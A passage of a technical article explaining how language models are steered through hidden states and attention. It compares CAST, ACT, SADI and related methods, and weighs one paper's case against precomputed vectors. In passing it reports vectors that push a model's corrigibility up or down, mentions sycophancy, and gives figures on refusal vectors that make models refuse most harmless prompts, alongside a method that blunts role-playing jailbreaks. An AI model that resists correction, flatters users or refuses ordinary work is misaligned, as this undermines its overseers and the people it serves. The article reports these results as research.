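# Hidden-state steering and attention-level steering of language models: how far fixed concept vectors can follow a changing text

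## What is steering, and where in a language model can it act?

Steering means changing what a language model writes by intervening in its computation while it runs. It leaves the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged, so turning off the intervention restores the original model. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on new examples, and prompting changes only the input text. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) compares steering with both and treats it as a distinct form of adaptation, attractive because it acts locally and is easy to undo. Researchers have used steering to alter a model's tone, factual accuracy and readiness to refuse harmful requests.

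Hidden-state steering changes the vectors of numbers that a model computes as it produces each word, usually by adding a vector that represents a concept or trait, such as flattery or cheerfulness. Attention-level steering changes how strongly the model draws on chosen words in its prompt, typically those of an instruction. Critics of hidden-state steering argue that its vector cannot follow a changing text because it is computed before the model starts writing, and that it covers only the traits it was built for. Whether they are right depends on how a model produces text.

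### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given the tokens so far, it produces a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Some methods steer at the last stage, by changing the logits. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant to the logits of tokens that are statistically typical of, for instance, polite writing. Most steering acts earlier, inside the model.

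Inside, in nearly every current language model, is a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each token enters as a vector, that is, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2 XL, a model that served in early steering experiments), and this vector passes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, a small network that works on each token by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

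h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

(The formulas leave out a rescaling step called normalisation.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and all layers pass information through it. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Hidden-state steering relies on this, because later layers process a vector added by an experimenter in the same way as one added by an earlier layer.

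An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each making its own contribution to the stream. From the vector at each token, a head computes three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. The head matches the current token's query against the keys of all tokens up to that point, using a dot product (multiply the entries pairwise and sum). It turns the matches into shares that add up to 1, and copies in an average of the values weighted by those shares. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this for all tokens at once as

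Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. The division by √d_k keeps long vectors from producing enormous dot products. The number that goes into the softmax is the attention score, and the share that comes out is the attention weight. If a head compares its query with just two tokens and the scores are 1 and 2, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. Since the weights always sum to 1, a token can gain weight only at the expense of the others.

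Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head does two separable jobs. Its queries and keys determine which tokens it copies from, and its values determine what it copies. Steering can therefore change which tokens a head attends to without changing the information at those tokens, or vice versa.

During generation, the model also keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it can reuse them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the cache holds no queries because the attention output at step t uses the keys and values of every token so far but only the newest token's query. The model therefore processes the prompt once, stores its keys and values, and adds one new key-value pair per layer and head at each step. The keys and values of an instruction at the start of the prompt stay unchanged in the cache throughout the answer, and the model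 compares each new token's query with those keys.

### The difference-in-means recipe

A steering vector is a direction in activation space, the space of all values a hidden-state vector could take. The hope is that "cheerful" corresponds to roughly the same direction whatever the model is writing about. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) base the approach on repeated observations that language models represent many concepts as straight-line directions. The most common way to find such a direction, difference-in-means, requires no training, only some runs of the model and a subtraction. This method is easiest to follow in a toy model whose residual stream has two dimensions instead of thousands.

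1. Write contrasting prompts. Put the same questions to the model twice, once with an instruction to be cheerful and once with an instruction to be neutral.
2. Record the activations. Pick a layer and note the residual-stream vector there, averaged over the tokens of each response. Suppose question one gives (3, 6) for the cheerful response and (1, 1) for the neutral one, and question two gives (6, 3) and (2, 0).
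3. Average and subtract. The cheerful mean is (4.5, 4.5), the neutral mean is (1.5, 0.5), and the steering vector is their difference, v = (3, 4).
4. Add the vector while the model writes, scaled by a steering strength α: h' = h + αv.

If the current activation is h = (2, 1) and α is 0.5, the steered activation is (3.5, 3). A negative strength pushes away from the trait, so α = −0.5 gives (0.5, −1). Setting α = 2 gives (8, 9), which is far outside anything the model produced in the recordings, so later layers receive an input unlike their usual ones. This is roughly what happens in oversteering, where the push is so strong that the text gets worse.

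The two questions give differences of (2, 5) and (4, 3), which average to v = (3, 4). Averaging keeps what the questions share and dilutes what belongs to only one of them, which is why practical versions use many more than two. The layer and the strength are still chosen by trial and error. This kind of steering is static, because v doesn't change with the text. With α at 0.5, it adds the same vector, (1.5, 2), at the first word of an answer and at the five-hundredth, whether the question is about tax or bereavement.

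### Where the recipe came from

Before 2023, some researchers found steering vectors by gradient descent, a numerical search they had to repeat for each new vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs no such search. The method takes a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts the activations for one from those for the other before generation begins, and adds the result to the residual stream at some of the token positions. The steered model continued the opening "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector built from the word "weddings" brought wedding-related words into more than 90% of GPT-2 XL's completions at the best layer, against about 2% without steering. On a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, steering the 6.7-billion-parameter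 model OPT lowered its toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8.

Two months later Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, made such methods part of a larger programme for reading and controlling what a model represents. They too started from contrasting inputs, typically between 5 and 128 of them, but mostly extracted the direction by principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. They called the result a reading vector and acknowledged that it pushes the activations the same way regardless of the input. The contrast vector, which they also proposed, partly solves this problem. While the model is answering, one runs the current input through it under two contrasting prompts and steers with the difference between the two sets of activations. Zou and colleagues found this a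 considerably stronger baseline, but it requires extra computation for every input.

Most later work nevertheless computed the vector by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, which takes less computation. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, "A" or "B". One letter expresses the behaviour and the other its opposite. The experimenters record the activations at the answer letter, average the differences over all pairs, and add the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the effect was largest around layer 13.

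On 50 held-out questions about corrigibility (here, willingness to let people change the model), the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 unsteered, 0.83 when the steering vector was added with a multiplier of +1, and 0.45 with a multiplier of −1. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, changed little in the same model, from 0.63 unsteered to 0.60 with the vector added. Larger multipliers damaged the quality of free-form answers, so Panickssery and colleagues kept to a modest range. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used the same protocol in a much broader test and found no evidence in the literature that other ways of combining the examples do better than the mean difference. They also shuffled which letter stood for the behaviour, because otherwise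 the vector might simply encode "A" versus "B".

The current form of the method is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Izawa and colleagues describe the pipeline as using five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). One prompt in each pair is designed to induce a trait and the other to suppress it. Twenty questions, each asked under all ten prompts, yield 200 responses. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the trait-inducing and trait-suppressing prompts. The activations are averaged over all tokens of a response instead of taken at one answer letter, which brings the recording closer to how the model writes. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) adds a quality check to its vectors for traits such as altruism. A second language model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait, and a pair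 counts only if the positive response scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50.

Inventories of vectors have grown quickly because language models can now write the prompts and judge the responses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) builds vectors for 53 traits and tests each at strengths up to 2.5. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) builds them for 240 traits and for 275 roles ranging from editor to ghost. These lists are still finite, and someone has to think of a trait before anyone can extract a vector for it.

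### Emphasis instead of concepts

Attention-level steering needs no steering vector. It makes the attention heads give more weight to the instruction span, the tokens of the prompt that state the instruction. In the earlier example of a head with scores of 1 and 2, suppose the token with score 1 belongs to the instruction "answer in French" and the other to the user's question. Adding a bias of 1 to the instruction's score makes the two scores equal and raises the instruction's weight from 0.27 to 0.5. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, describe several methods as changes to the scores just before the softmax. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, instead multiply the instruction's stored keys by a factor greater than 1, which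 scales the scores that those keys produce. Both approaches change the emphasis on words already in the prompt, so they can strengthen any instruction that someone can write down, but only if the prompt contains it.

Titles don't reliably show which kind of steering a paper is about. Guardieiro and colleagues call hidden-state steering "latent steering", while Kang and Kim use "activation steering" for both kinds.

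### Site, source and adaptation

Acting on hidden states, computing the intervention in advance, and keeping it unchanged during generation are separate design choices. Existing methods combine them in many ways, but people often treat them as one property when they argue about steering.

The site of an intervention is where it acts, either the residual stream or attention. Within attention, a method can alter the scores and keys, which changes which tokens a head copies from, or it can alter the heads' outputs. Izawa and colleagues add difference-in-means vectors to the outputs of three heads in one layer. This is still hidden-state steering, even though it takes place inside an attention layer, because it changes activation vectors and leaves those heads' attention weights unchanged.

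The source of a steering method is where the content of its push comes from. Difference-in-means vectors are computed offline from example texts. Attention-level methods take their content from the prompt, although PASTA also needs offline tests to choose which heads to steer. Contrast vectors also come from the prompt, in the sense that the model computes them from the current input. The content can also be learned. *COLD-Steer* (2026) mentions work that learns a vector by optimisation, work that learns a transformation of the activations, and work that trains one language model to inspect and steer the activations of another. Once training ends, a learned vector is as fixed as one computed by subtraction, but a learned transformation takes the current activation as its input, so the change it makes can differ from token to token.

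What adapts during use may be nothing at all, or it may be the presence of the intervention (whether it acts), its strength or its direction. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed, shows how an offline vector can be part of an adaptive method. They compute a direction that separates a chat model's usual assistant persona from the other roles it can play. While the model runs, they measure how far each activation extends along that direction and intervene only when it falls below a threshold τ:

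h ← h − u · min(⟨h, u⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, u⟩ is the dot product, and u can be thought of as the direction scaled to length 1. For the toy vector (3, 4), u is (0.6, 0.8). With τ = 4, the activation (2, 1) extends only 2 units along u, so the formula adds the missing 2 units and gives (3.2, 2.6). The activation (3, 4) extends 5 units, so it is unchanged. The direction stays fixed, but whether the formula pushes, and how strongly, depends on the token. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the best settings cut harmful responses to role-playing jailbreaks (prompts that give a model a character to get around its safeguards) by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four ability tests. Lu and colleagues chose those settings based on results on these same measures, so the figures probably look somewhat better than they should. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also aims to steer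 only where the context requires it.

The table places one example in each kind of cell for which a clear case exists.

| Method | Site | Source | What adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition (Panickssery and colleagues) | Residual stream | Offline | Nothing |
| Activation capping (Lu and colleagues) | Residual stream | Offline | Presence and strength |
| Vectors found by gradient descent (earlier work that Turner and colleagues cite) | Hidden states | Learned | Nothing, once found |
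| Contrast vectors (Zou and colleagues) | Hidden states | Current input under two prompts | Direction |
| Vectors on three selected heads (Izawa and colleagues) | Outputs of attention heads | Offline | Nothing |
| InstABoost, a constant bias (Guardieiro and colleagues) | Attention scores | Prompt | Nothing |
| SpotLight, a bias that secures a minimum share of attention | Attention scores | Prompt | Presence and strength |
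| DIRECTER, key scaling with a check at each token (Kang and Kim) | Stored keys | Prompt | Presence and strength |

"Nothing" in the last column refers only to the intervention, whose effect can still change with the text. InstABoost adds the same number to the same scores at every step, but the resulting attention weight depends on the current query, which is new each time. A fixed vector in the residual stream also passes through later layers whose behaviour varies with the context. However, the vector itself, unlike an attention weight, does not depend on the text so far.

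Many published comparisons change more than one of these things at once. If SpotLight beats Contrastive Activation Addition on some task, the reason could be that attention is a better site, that the prompt describes the task better than a vector from unrelated examples, or that SpotLight adapts at every step. Comparing capping with plain addition along the same axis, or SpotLight with InstABoost, comes much closer to isolating the effect of adaptation.

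## What is the argument against vectors computed in advance?

Kang and Kim argue against precomputed vectors in one paragraph of an appendix on related work, where they explain why they think hidden-state steering falls short. Their paper introduces DIRECTER, a method that steers attention and adjusts the steering strength at every token. Their argument has the following steps.

1. Hidden-state methods rely on signals that researchers compute beforehand, usually from a separate set of examples.
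2. The resulting vector stands for a concept whose place in activation space nobody revises once the model starts writing. Kang and Kim call this a static "concept space".
3. The ideal steering direction may shift as the text grows.
4. A precomputed vector therefore adapts poorly to the text at hand, and it reaches only the traits that someone defined in advance.

IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, includes a prompt to write two jokes about rockets, without commas, separated by six asterisks. A vector computed in advance to make asterisks more likely would help between the jokes and do harm everywhere else. Attention-level steering only increases attention to the words "6 asterisk symbols", and the model still determines when they apply.

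Kang and Kim direct this argument not only at plain addition of a constant vector but also at three methods that other researchers call dynamic or adaptive: CAST, ACT and SADI. In their view these are adaptive only in form, because each still depends on traits defined offline. All three date from 2024, and their published results come from models that newer ones have since replaced. They are still useful for testing the argument because each lets a different part of the intervention vary.

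### CAST: a switch in front of a fixed vector

A refusal vector added to every input makes a model refuse everything, including harmless questions. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a switch in front of it. Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v produces refusal, and the condition vector c detects a kind of prompt, such as a harmful one:

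h' = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The function f returns 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Take c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.7. The activation (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.8, so the formula adds αv. The activation (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6, so nothing happens. (The actual software also passes the projection through a squashing function, and in some models the switch turns on below the threshold instead of above it.)

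Both vectors come from data prepared in advance. For refusal, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 pairs of typical openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me", which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. For harmfulness, they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and contrasted them with harmless ones. They extracted each vector by principal component analysis, then used a grid search to find the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separated harmful from harmless prompts.

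The switch worked well. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the unsteered refusal rate was 19.3% on harmful prompts and 1.0% on harmless ones. Adding the refusal vector for every prompt raised these rates to 98.0% and 91.8%. With the switch, they were 83.3% and 2.4%. Across the seven models tested, unconditional steering made the models refuse between 46% and 99% of harmless prompts, and CAST between 2% and 7%. Both methods used the same refusal vector, so the comparison isolates the effect of the switch. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of such interventions, still compares CAST with unconditional steering, using the same refusal vector and strength for both.

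CAST adapts to the prompt but is static from then on. Its formula could run at every token, and Lee and colleagues write in their main text that the condition may appear in the prompt or in the generated text. According to their appendix, however, the software checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, and if the check succeeds, it adds the behaviour vector at every later step. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which reimplements CAST from the official code, follows the same procedure. An answer that turns harmful halfway through, after an innocent-looking prompt, would not trigger the behaviour vector. Kang and Kim's description therefore fits CAST closely.

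### ACT: several vectors, each with its own dial

In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make models more truthful. They doubted that every activation needs the same amount of steering, or that one vector can correct every kind of false answer. Their method, ACT, has an offline stage and an online stage.

Offline, the method takes questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to draw out false answers, such as conspiracy theories and common confusions. For each question, it averages the activations for the true answers and subtracts the average for the false ones. A clustering algorithm then groups these directions. For each group, the method trains probes on the model's attention heads. A probe is a small classifier that turns a head's output, a, into a number p(a) between 0 and 1, which is high when the output resembles those for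 truthful answers. The method keeps the heads whose probes are most accurate.

Online, ACT changes the output of each selected head. In slightly simplified notation:

a' = a + Σ α(1 − p_c(a) + β) v_c

The sum is over the groups c, v_c is the steering vector for a group (in most of the experiments, the probe's own weights), and α and β are constants. The steering is stronger when the probe gives the current activation a lower truthfulness score. Because the probes take the newest token's activations as input, the steering strength can change at every step.

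Kang and Kim describe ACT as adapting its strength, which is correct for each vector alone. When several vectors act together, the direction of the total push also changes. Suppose a head has two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with α = 1 and β = 0. If the probes output 0.9 and 0.2, the total push is (0.1, 0.8). If they output 0.3 and 0.8 a few tokens later, it is (0.7, 0.2). The push has changed from mostly vertical to mostly horizontal, although both vectors are the same as before. The offline stage fixes the set of directions available for mixing, so "concept space" is a better name for the restriction than "vector".

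On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, ACT raised the benchmark's main score (the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones) from 23.1% to 42.3%. The best fixed-vector method in the comparison reached 31.6%. Human raters confirmed the improvement but found it smaller than the automatic judge's scores suggested. They rated 47.9% of the steered answers truthful, compared with 58.0% under the automatic judge.

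Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of ACT separately, and those results bear directly on Kang and Kim's argument.

| Version of ACT on LLaMA-7B | Main score (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 23.1 |
| One vector, constant strength | 27.6 |
| One vector, adaptive strength | 29.7 |
| Several vectors, constant strength | 40.4 |
| Several vectors, adaptive strength | 42.3 |

Adaptive strength added about 2 points, whether the model had one vector or several. Using several vectors added about 13, even at constant strength. So most of ACT's advantage came from covering more kinds of error, and a completely static version kept nearly all of it. This is evidence against the idea that fixed vectors were limited mainly by a lack of adaptation, at least on TruthfulQA, where answers are too short for the text to change much.

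### SADI: the input supplies the push

SADI is the hardest of the three to fit into Kang and Kim's argument, because it adds no stored vector at all. Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, begin in the usual way. They run the model on questions with correct and incorrect answers, record the activations at the last token, and average the differences into a vector D. An ordinary method would now add D. SADI uses it only to decide where to act. It marks the K elements with the largest differences in a mask M, which has a 1 at each chosen element and a 0 everywhere else, and then throws the differences away. When a user's input arrives, with activations A, the method computes

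A' = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and δ is a constant. In other words, SADI multiplies the chosen elements by 1 + δ and leaves the rest alone.

With a mask of (0, 1) and δ = 0.5, the activation (2, 1) becomes (2, 1.5), a change of (0, 0.5). The activation (2, −4) becomes (2, −6), a change of (0, −2), which points in the opposite direction even though the mask and δ are the same. A fixed vector such as D = (3, 4), with the same mask and δ, would add (0, 2) both times. SADI amplifies the input's own values at the elements the mask selects, so it can't push an element towards the opposite sign, and it has no effect on an element that is zero.

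Three versions were tested on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, acting on attention heads, hidden states or individual neurons. Over seven multiple-choice tasks, the attention-head version averaged 70.1% correct, against 64.9% without steering and 68.4% for Contrastive Activation Addition, the fixed-vector method of Panickssery and colleagues. Making the steering depend on the input evidently does not guarantee good results, since the hidden-state version averaged 66.1%, below the fixed vector, and cut the main score on open-ended TruthfulQA questions from 66.5% to 25.4%.

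A further experiment compared SADI with fixed steering at the same attention heads. It also included a version that scaled randomly chosen elements.

| Task | No steering | Fixed vector, chosen elements | Input's own activations, random elements | Input's own activations, chosen elements (SADI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 70.8 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 78.8 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 65.1 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 79.8 |
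| Winogrande (common sense) | 50.9 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 53.0 |
| SST2 (sentiment) | 88.6 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 41.6 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 |

A push that depends on the input beat a constant one on every task, but this supports Kang and Kim's third step less strongly than it first appears. Contrastive Activation Addition also uses a fixed vector, and it scored 75.2% on COPA and 74.7% on StoryCloze, well above the fixed version in the table. Part of the gap must therefore come from something other than the vector being fixed. The strength of the push may explain some of it, because the same δ multiplies D in one version and the input's activations in the other, and those can differ greatly in size.

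The results in the column for random elements pose a different problem for Kang and Kim. Scaling a random selection of the input's own activations beat the fixed vector on all five tasks, though by very little on two of them. A random mask contains no predefined trait, so if it still improves the answers, some of SADI's benefit doesn't come from an offline concept, and calling the method "restricted to pre-defined traits" leaves out part of how it works.

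It is less clear that SADI follows a text as it unfolds. Wang, Yang and Peng define the change at the last token of the user's input. The same rule would give a new change at each later token if it were reapplied there, but most of their tasks are multiple choice and have hardly any later tokens. Their results show the value of adapting to each input, as CAST also does, but provide little evidence about adapting from one sentence of an answer to the next.

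The three methods compare as follows.

| Method | Fixed before the model sees the input | Free to vary | Varies with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Both vectors, strength, threshold | Whether the vector acts | The prompt |
| ACT | Group vectors, probes, choice of heads | Strength of each vector, and so the direction of their sum | The current token |
| SADI | Mask, scaling constant | Size and direction of the change | The input's own activations |

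### Does the conclusion follow?

The table shows that Kang and Kim conclude too quickly that a method adapts poorly because researchers computed something in advance. A rule can stay fixed while its output changes with every input, as SADI's does. DIRECTER also works by fixed rules, with one scaling factor and one acceptance threshold for all tasks. How well a method adapts depends on the information its rule uses at each step. CAST's rule uses very little, since it checks the prompt once and reduces it to yes or no. SADI's rule uses the activations at thousands of places but can only amplify them. DIRECTER's rule uses a written instruction, which may say exactly what to do and when.

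Even a constant vector can have effects that vary with the text. The mathematics is simplest for a vector added to an attention head's queries, a case that Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, work out in full. If r is the vector and λ its strength, the attention score for a token with key k_j becomes

new score = old score + λ⟨r, k_j⟩ / √d

where d is the length of the key. The softmax ignores any amount added equally to all scores, so only the differences between tokens count:

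shift of token j relative to token m = λ⟨r, k_j − k_m⟩ / √d

The vector r is the same at every step, but its effect on attention depends on the keys, which change with the text. Suppose r = (1, 0) and λ = 1, ignoring the division by √d, and two tokens each start with half of the attention. If their keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the vector raises the first token's share to 0.88. If their keys are (1, 3) and (1, −1), both scores rise by 1 and the shares stay at one half. A vector in the residual stream has more complicated effects because, as Luo and colleagues point out, it changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs all at once.

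This only weakens the argument, because an effect that depends on the context may not be the one the context calls for. Luo and colleagues found that steering the queries often drew attention away from the few tokens a head relied on, especially at higher strengths. Removing the parts of the vector that most changed the relative attention scores protected the model's other abilities but lost most of the steering. So the steering worked largely through changes that depended on the text, but nobody had designed the vector to make those changes suit the text, and they also caused the damage.

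Only experiments can settle step 3 of the argument, that the ideal direction may shift, and Kang and Kim do not measure this. Their main experiments show that DIRECTER beats versions of itself with a constant strength, but they do not test whether the direction should change. Others also suspect that it should. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a paper on writing medical reports, calls a fixed vector brittle in long texts because it stays the same when the model's writing drifts away from the examples used to compute it. The paper instead trains a small network that uses the current hidden state to compute a new change at every token. This is still hidden-state steering, so a shifting ideal direction would be a reason to give up constant vectors, but it would leave open whether to act on hidden states or on attention.

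A more modest remedy is to switch a fixed vector on and off during the answer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared this with constant steering on 300 medical questions. Constant steering towards correct answers lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, turning 63 right answers wrong and correcting 39 wrong ones. The switched method used a probe to estimate at each token how likely the model was to answer correctly, and steered only when the estimate was low. The best versions avoided this loss, but none reliably improved accuracy over the unsteered model.

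The probe caused part of the problem. The experimenters had trained it on the last token of each text, and it misjudged the tokens in the middle. With the simplest rule, it indicated low confidence at 93% of tokens, so a method meant to be selective steered almost all the time. Even with a stricter threshold, the method steered at 61% of tokens. This is good evidence for a concern close to the one Kang and Kim state, that a detector built offline can become inaccurate as a text develops, just as a vector can. ACT also trains its probes on final tokens. The result doesn't show that steering in the same direction at better times, or in a different direction, would have worked.

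### Two meanings of "only pre-defined traits"

Kang and Kim also conclude that precomputed methods are restricted to predefined traits, which could mean two things.

"Computed in advance" could mean that someone has to build a vector before anyone can use it. This is true of CAST and ACT, and of SADI if one counts the mask. A user can type a new requirement in the middle of a conversation, but building a vector for it takes longer. How much this matters depends on how much time and data the preparation takes. Lee and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within an hour, and Wang, Yang and Peng found that 150 examples were enough for SADI's mask on COPA.

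Vectors computed in advance can also cover more cases than their names suggest. Lee and colleagues joined condition vectors with "or", so that a model refused both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They also reversed the comparison, so that a model answered only one type of prompt and refused everything else. The model then refused requests about gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which had been used to build the condition vectors. However, the behaviour was always refusal, because combining conditions widens the range of prompts that trigger a behaviour but adds no new behaviours. The contrast vectors of Zou and colleagues are computed from the current input, so they need no advance preparation.

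The phrase could also mean that some traits have no good vector, however long one searches. This limit would come from how models represent things, and it would be far more serious. For example, "exactly two jokes with six asterisks between them" may not correspond to any single direction in activation space. One can't tell whether it does from how CAST, ACT or SADI works. Finding out requires building vectors for many traits and seeing which ones work.

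Results in the original papers suggest that vectors vary in quality. In CAST, restricting a model to one subject worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and Lee and colleagues traced the difference to how distinct each subject was from the others. ACT's vectors came from TruthfulQA, where they nearly doubled the main score. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the same vectors raised LLaMA's score only from 50.6 to 52.5, and on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, from 35.0 to 36.9. The metrics differ, so the gains aren't exactly comparable, but a vector labelled "truthfulness" may mostly encode something narrower, such as resistance to the particular misconceptions in its examples.

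### What Kang and Kim tested

The argument in the appendix is based on the design of hidden-state methods, and the appendix reports no experiment on them. The main experiments also leave these methods out, including CAST, ACT, SADI and plain addition of a vector. They compare DIRECTER with the unsteered model, three ways of rewording the prompt, and two earlier attention-level methods, PASTA and SpotLight.

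The other appendices cover design choices, computing overhead, sensitivity to settings and ratings by human judges, and none of them tests a hidden-state method. One comes close to a comparison, because Kang and Kim try DIRECTER on refusal and on correcting false claims, much the same behaviours that CAST and ACT target. They put an instruction such as "politely refuse any request that could pose potential risk" before each question and steer attention towards it. On 660 prompts from SORRY-Bench, which also supplied CAST's harmful test prompts, the success rate rose from 59.9% to between 62.0% and 63.8%, depending on the acceptance threshold. On 210 prompts containing misinformation, the share of corrected claims rose from 94.3% to between 96.7% and 98.1%. Both tests compared DIRECTER only with the unsteered model. CAST's much larger gains on harmful prompts came from other models, which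 mostly refused far less to begin with, so the two sets of figures don't show which method is better.

Kang and Kim make much the same complaint about two attention-level methods, PASTA and SpotLight, which they call static or manually tuned and say don't adapt to the evolving text. With 1,000 examples, PASTA's offline search through the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B takes more than a million runs of the model. SpotLight needs no such search, but its user sets a target share of attention for the instruction that stays the same throughout.

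"Static" is a strange word for SpotLight, because its push grows or shrinks at each step to meet a fixed target. By that standard DIRECTER is static too, since its scaling factor and threshold never change and it ranks the model's layers only once, after reading the prompt. Kang and Kim call the other methods static because they lack DIRECTER's check, which compares the steered and unsteered predictions at each token and reduces the steering when they differ too much. They show that adding this check also helps PASTA and SpotLight. The check uses only the model's next-token predictions, so it could also be applied to steering with a precomputed vector. That experiment would separate the effect of the check from the effect of the vector's origin.

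## Does the best steering direction change as the text unfolds?

To make Kang and Kim's premise of a shifting direction precise, write the steered activation at token t as

h'(t) = h(t) + α(t) · v(t)

where v(t) is the direction of the push and α(t) its strength. Ordinary steering keeps both constant. If only the strength has to change, a vector computed offline is still good enough and just needs a schedule or a switch. The premise is about v(t), and specifically about changes in v(t) between the tokens of a single answer. If a question about tax needs one direction and a question about bereavement needs another, a method could compute a vector when the prompt arrives and keep it for the whole answer.

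### Changing only the strength

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, varied the steering strength but kept the direction fixed. Xie took the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Xie looked for directions that were among the most active when a maths prompt included worked examples, but not when it lacked them, and steered with one of these while the model wrote its answer.

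At constant strength this went badly. With a coefficient of 600, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model got stuck writing "Since Since Since". With 200 it solved some problems, but fewer than with the schedule Xie tried next:

α(t) = α · (1 / (1 + ωt))^k

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the steering strength is 400 at the first token of the answer, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. The steering is adaptive only in that its strength changes with the step number, and the schedule is the same whatever the model writes.

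The results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model give a good idea of what the vector was doing. GSM8K and SVAMP are sets of school maths problems, and an answer counts as correct here if it contains the right number.

| Setting | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| Autoencoder direction, decaying strength | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| No steering, "to" added to the prompt | 51.6 | 68.3 |
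| Difference-in-means vector | 58.7 | 56.0 |
| No steering, "First" added to the prompt | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| No steering, eight worked examples | 69.7 | 80.6 |

The difference-in-means vector made the model begin its answers with "First", and typing "First" at the end of the prompt worked about as well. The autoencoder direction worked about as well as typing "to". So the vectors probably had most of their effect on the opening words, after which the model could continue without steering and more of it only interfered. This is good evidence that the right strength can change within an answer. It is unclear whether a different direction would have helped later on, because Xie didn't try one, and the higher scores with worked examples leave room for improvement.

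Steering that weakens as the answer goes on would make less sense for a trait that every word should have. For instructions about format, Xie kept the strength constant throughout the answer. A difference-in-means vector made the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model write valid JSON (a data format) 97.6% of the time and all-lowercase text 95.6% of the time, although the prompt mentioned neither. The rate for all-uppercase text was 65.5%. These results show that a constant vector can sustain some traits through a whole answer, but Xie didn't test the decaying schedule on these tasks, so the two schedules can't be compared.

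### Moving the same vector to other tokens

The strength a model tolerates also depends on which tokens receive the vector. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mainly studied why one vector works on some prompts and fails on others, but they also compared four placements of difference-in-means vectors. For each placement, they looked for the smallest multiplier at which most outputs became corrupted or incoherent.

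| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens, prompt and answer | 3 | 3 |
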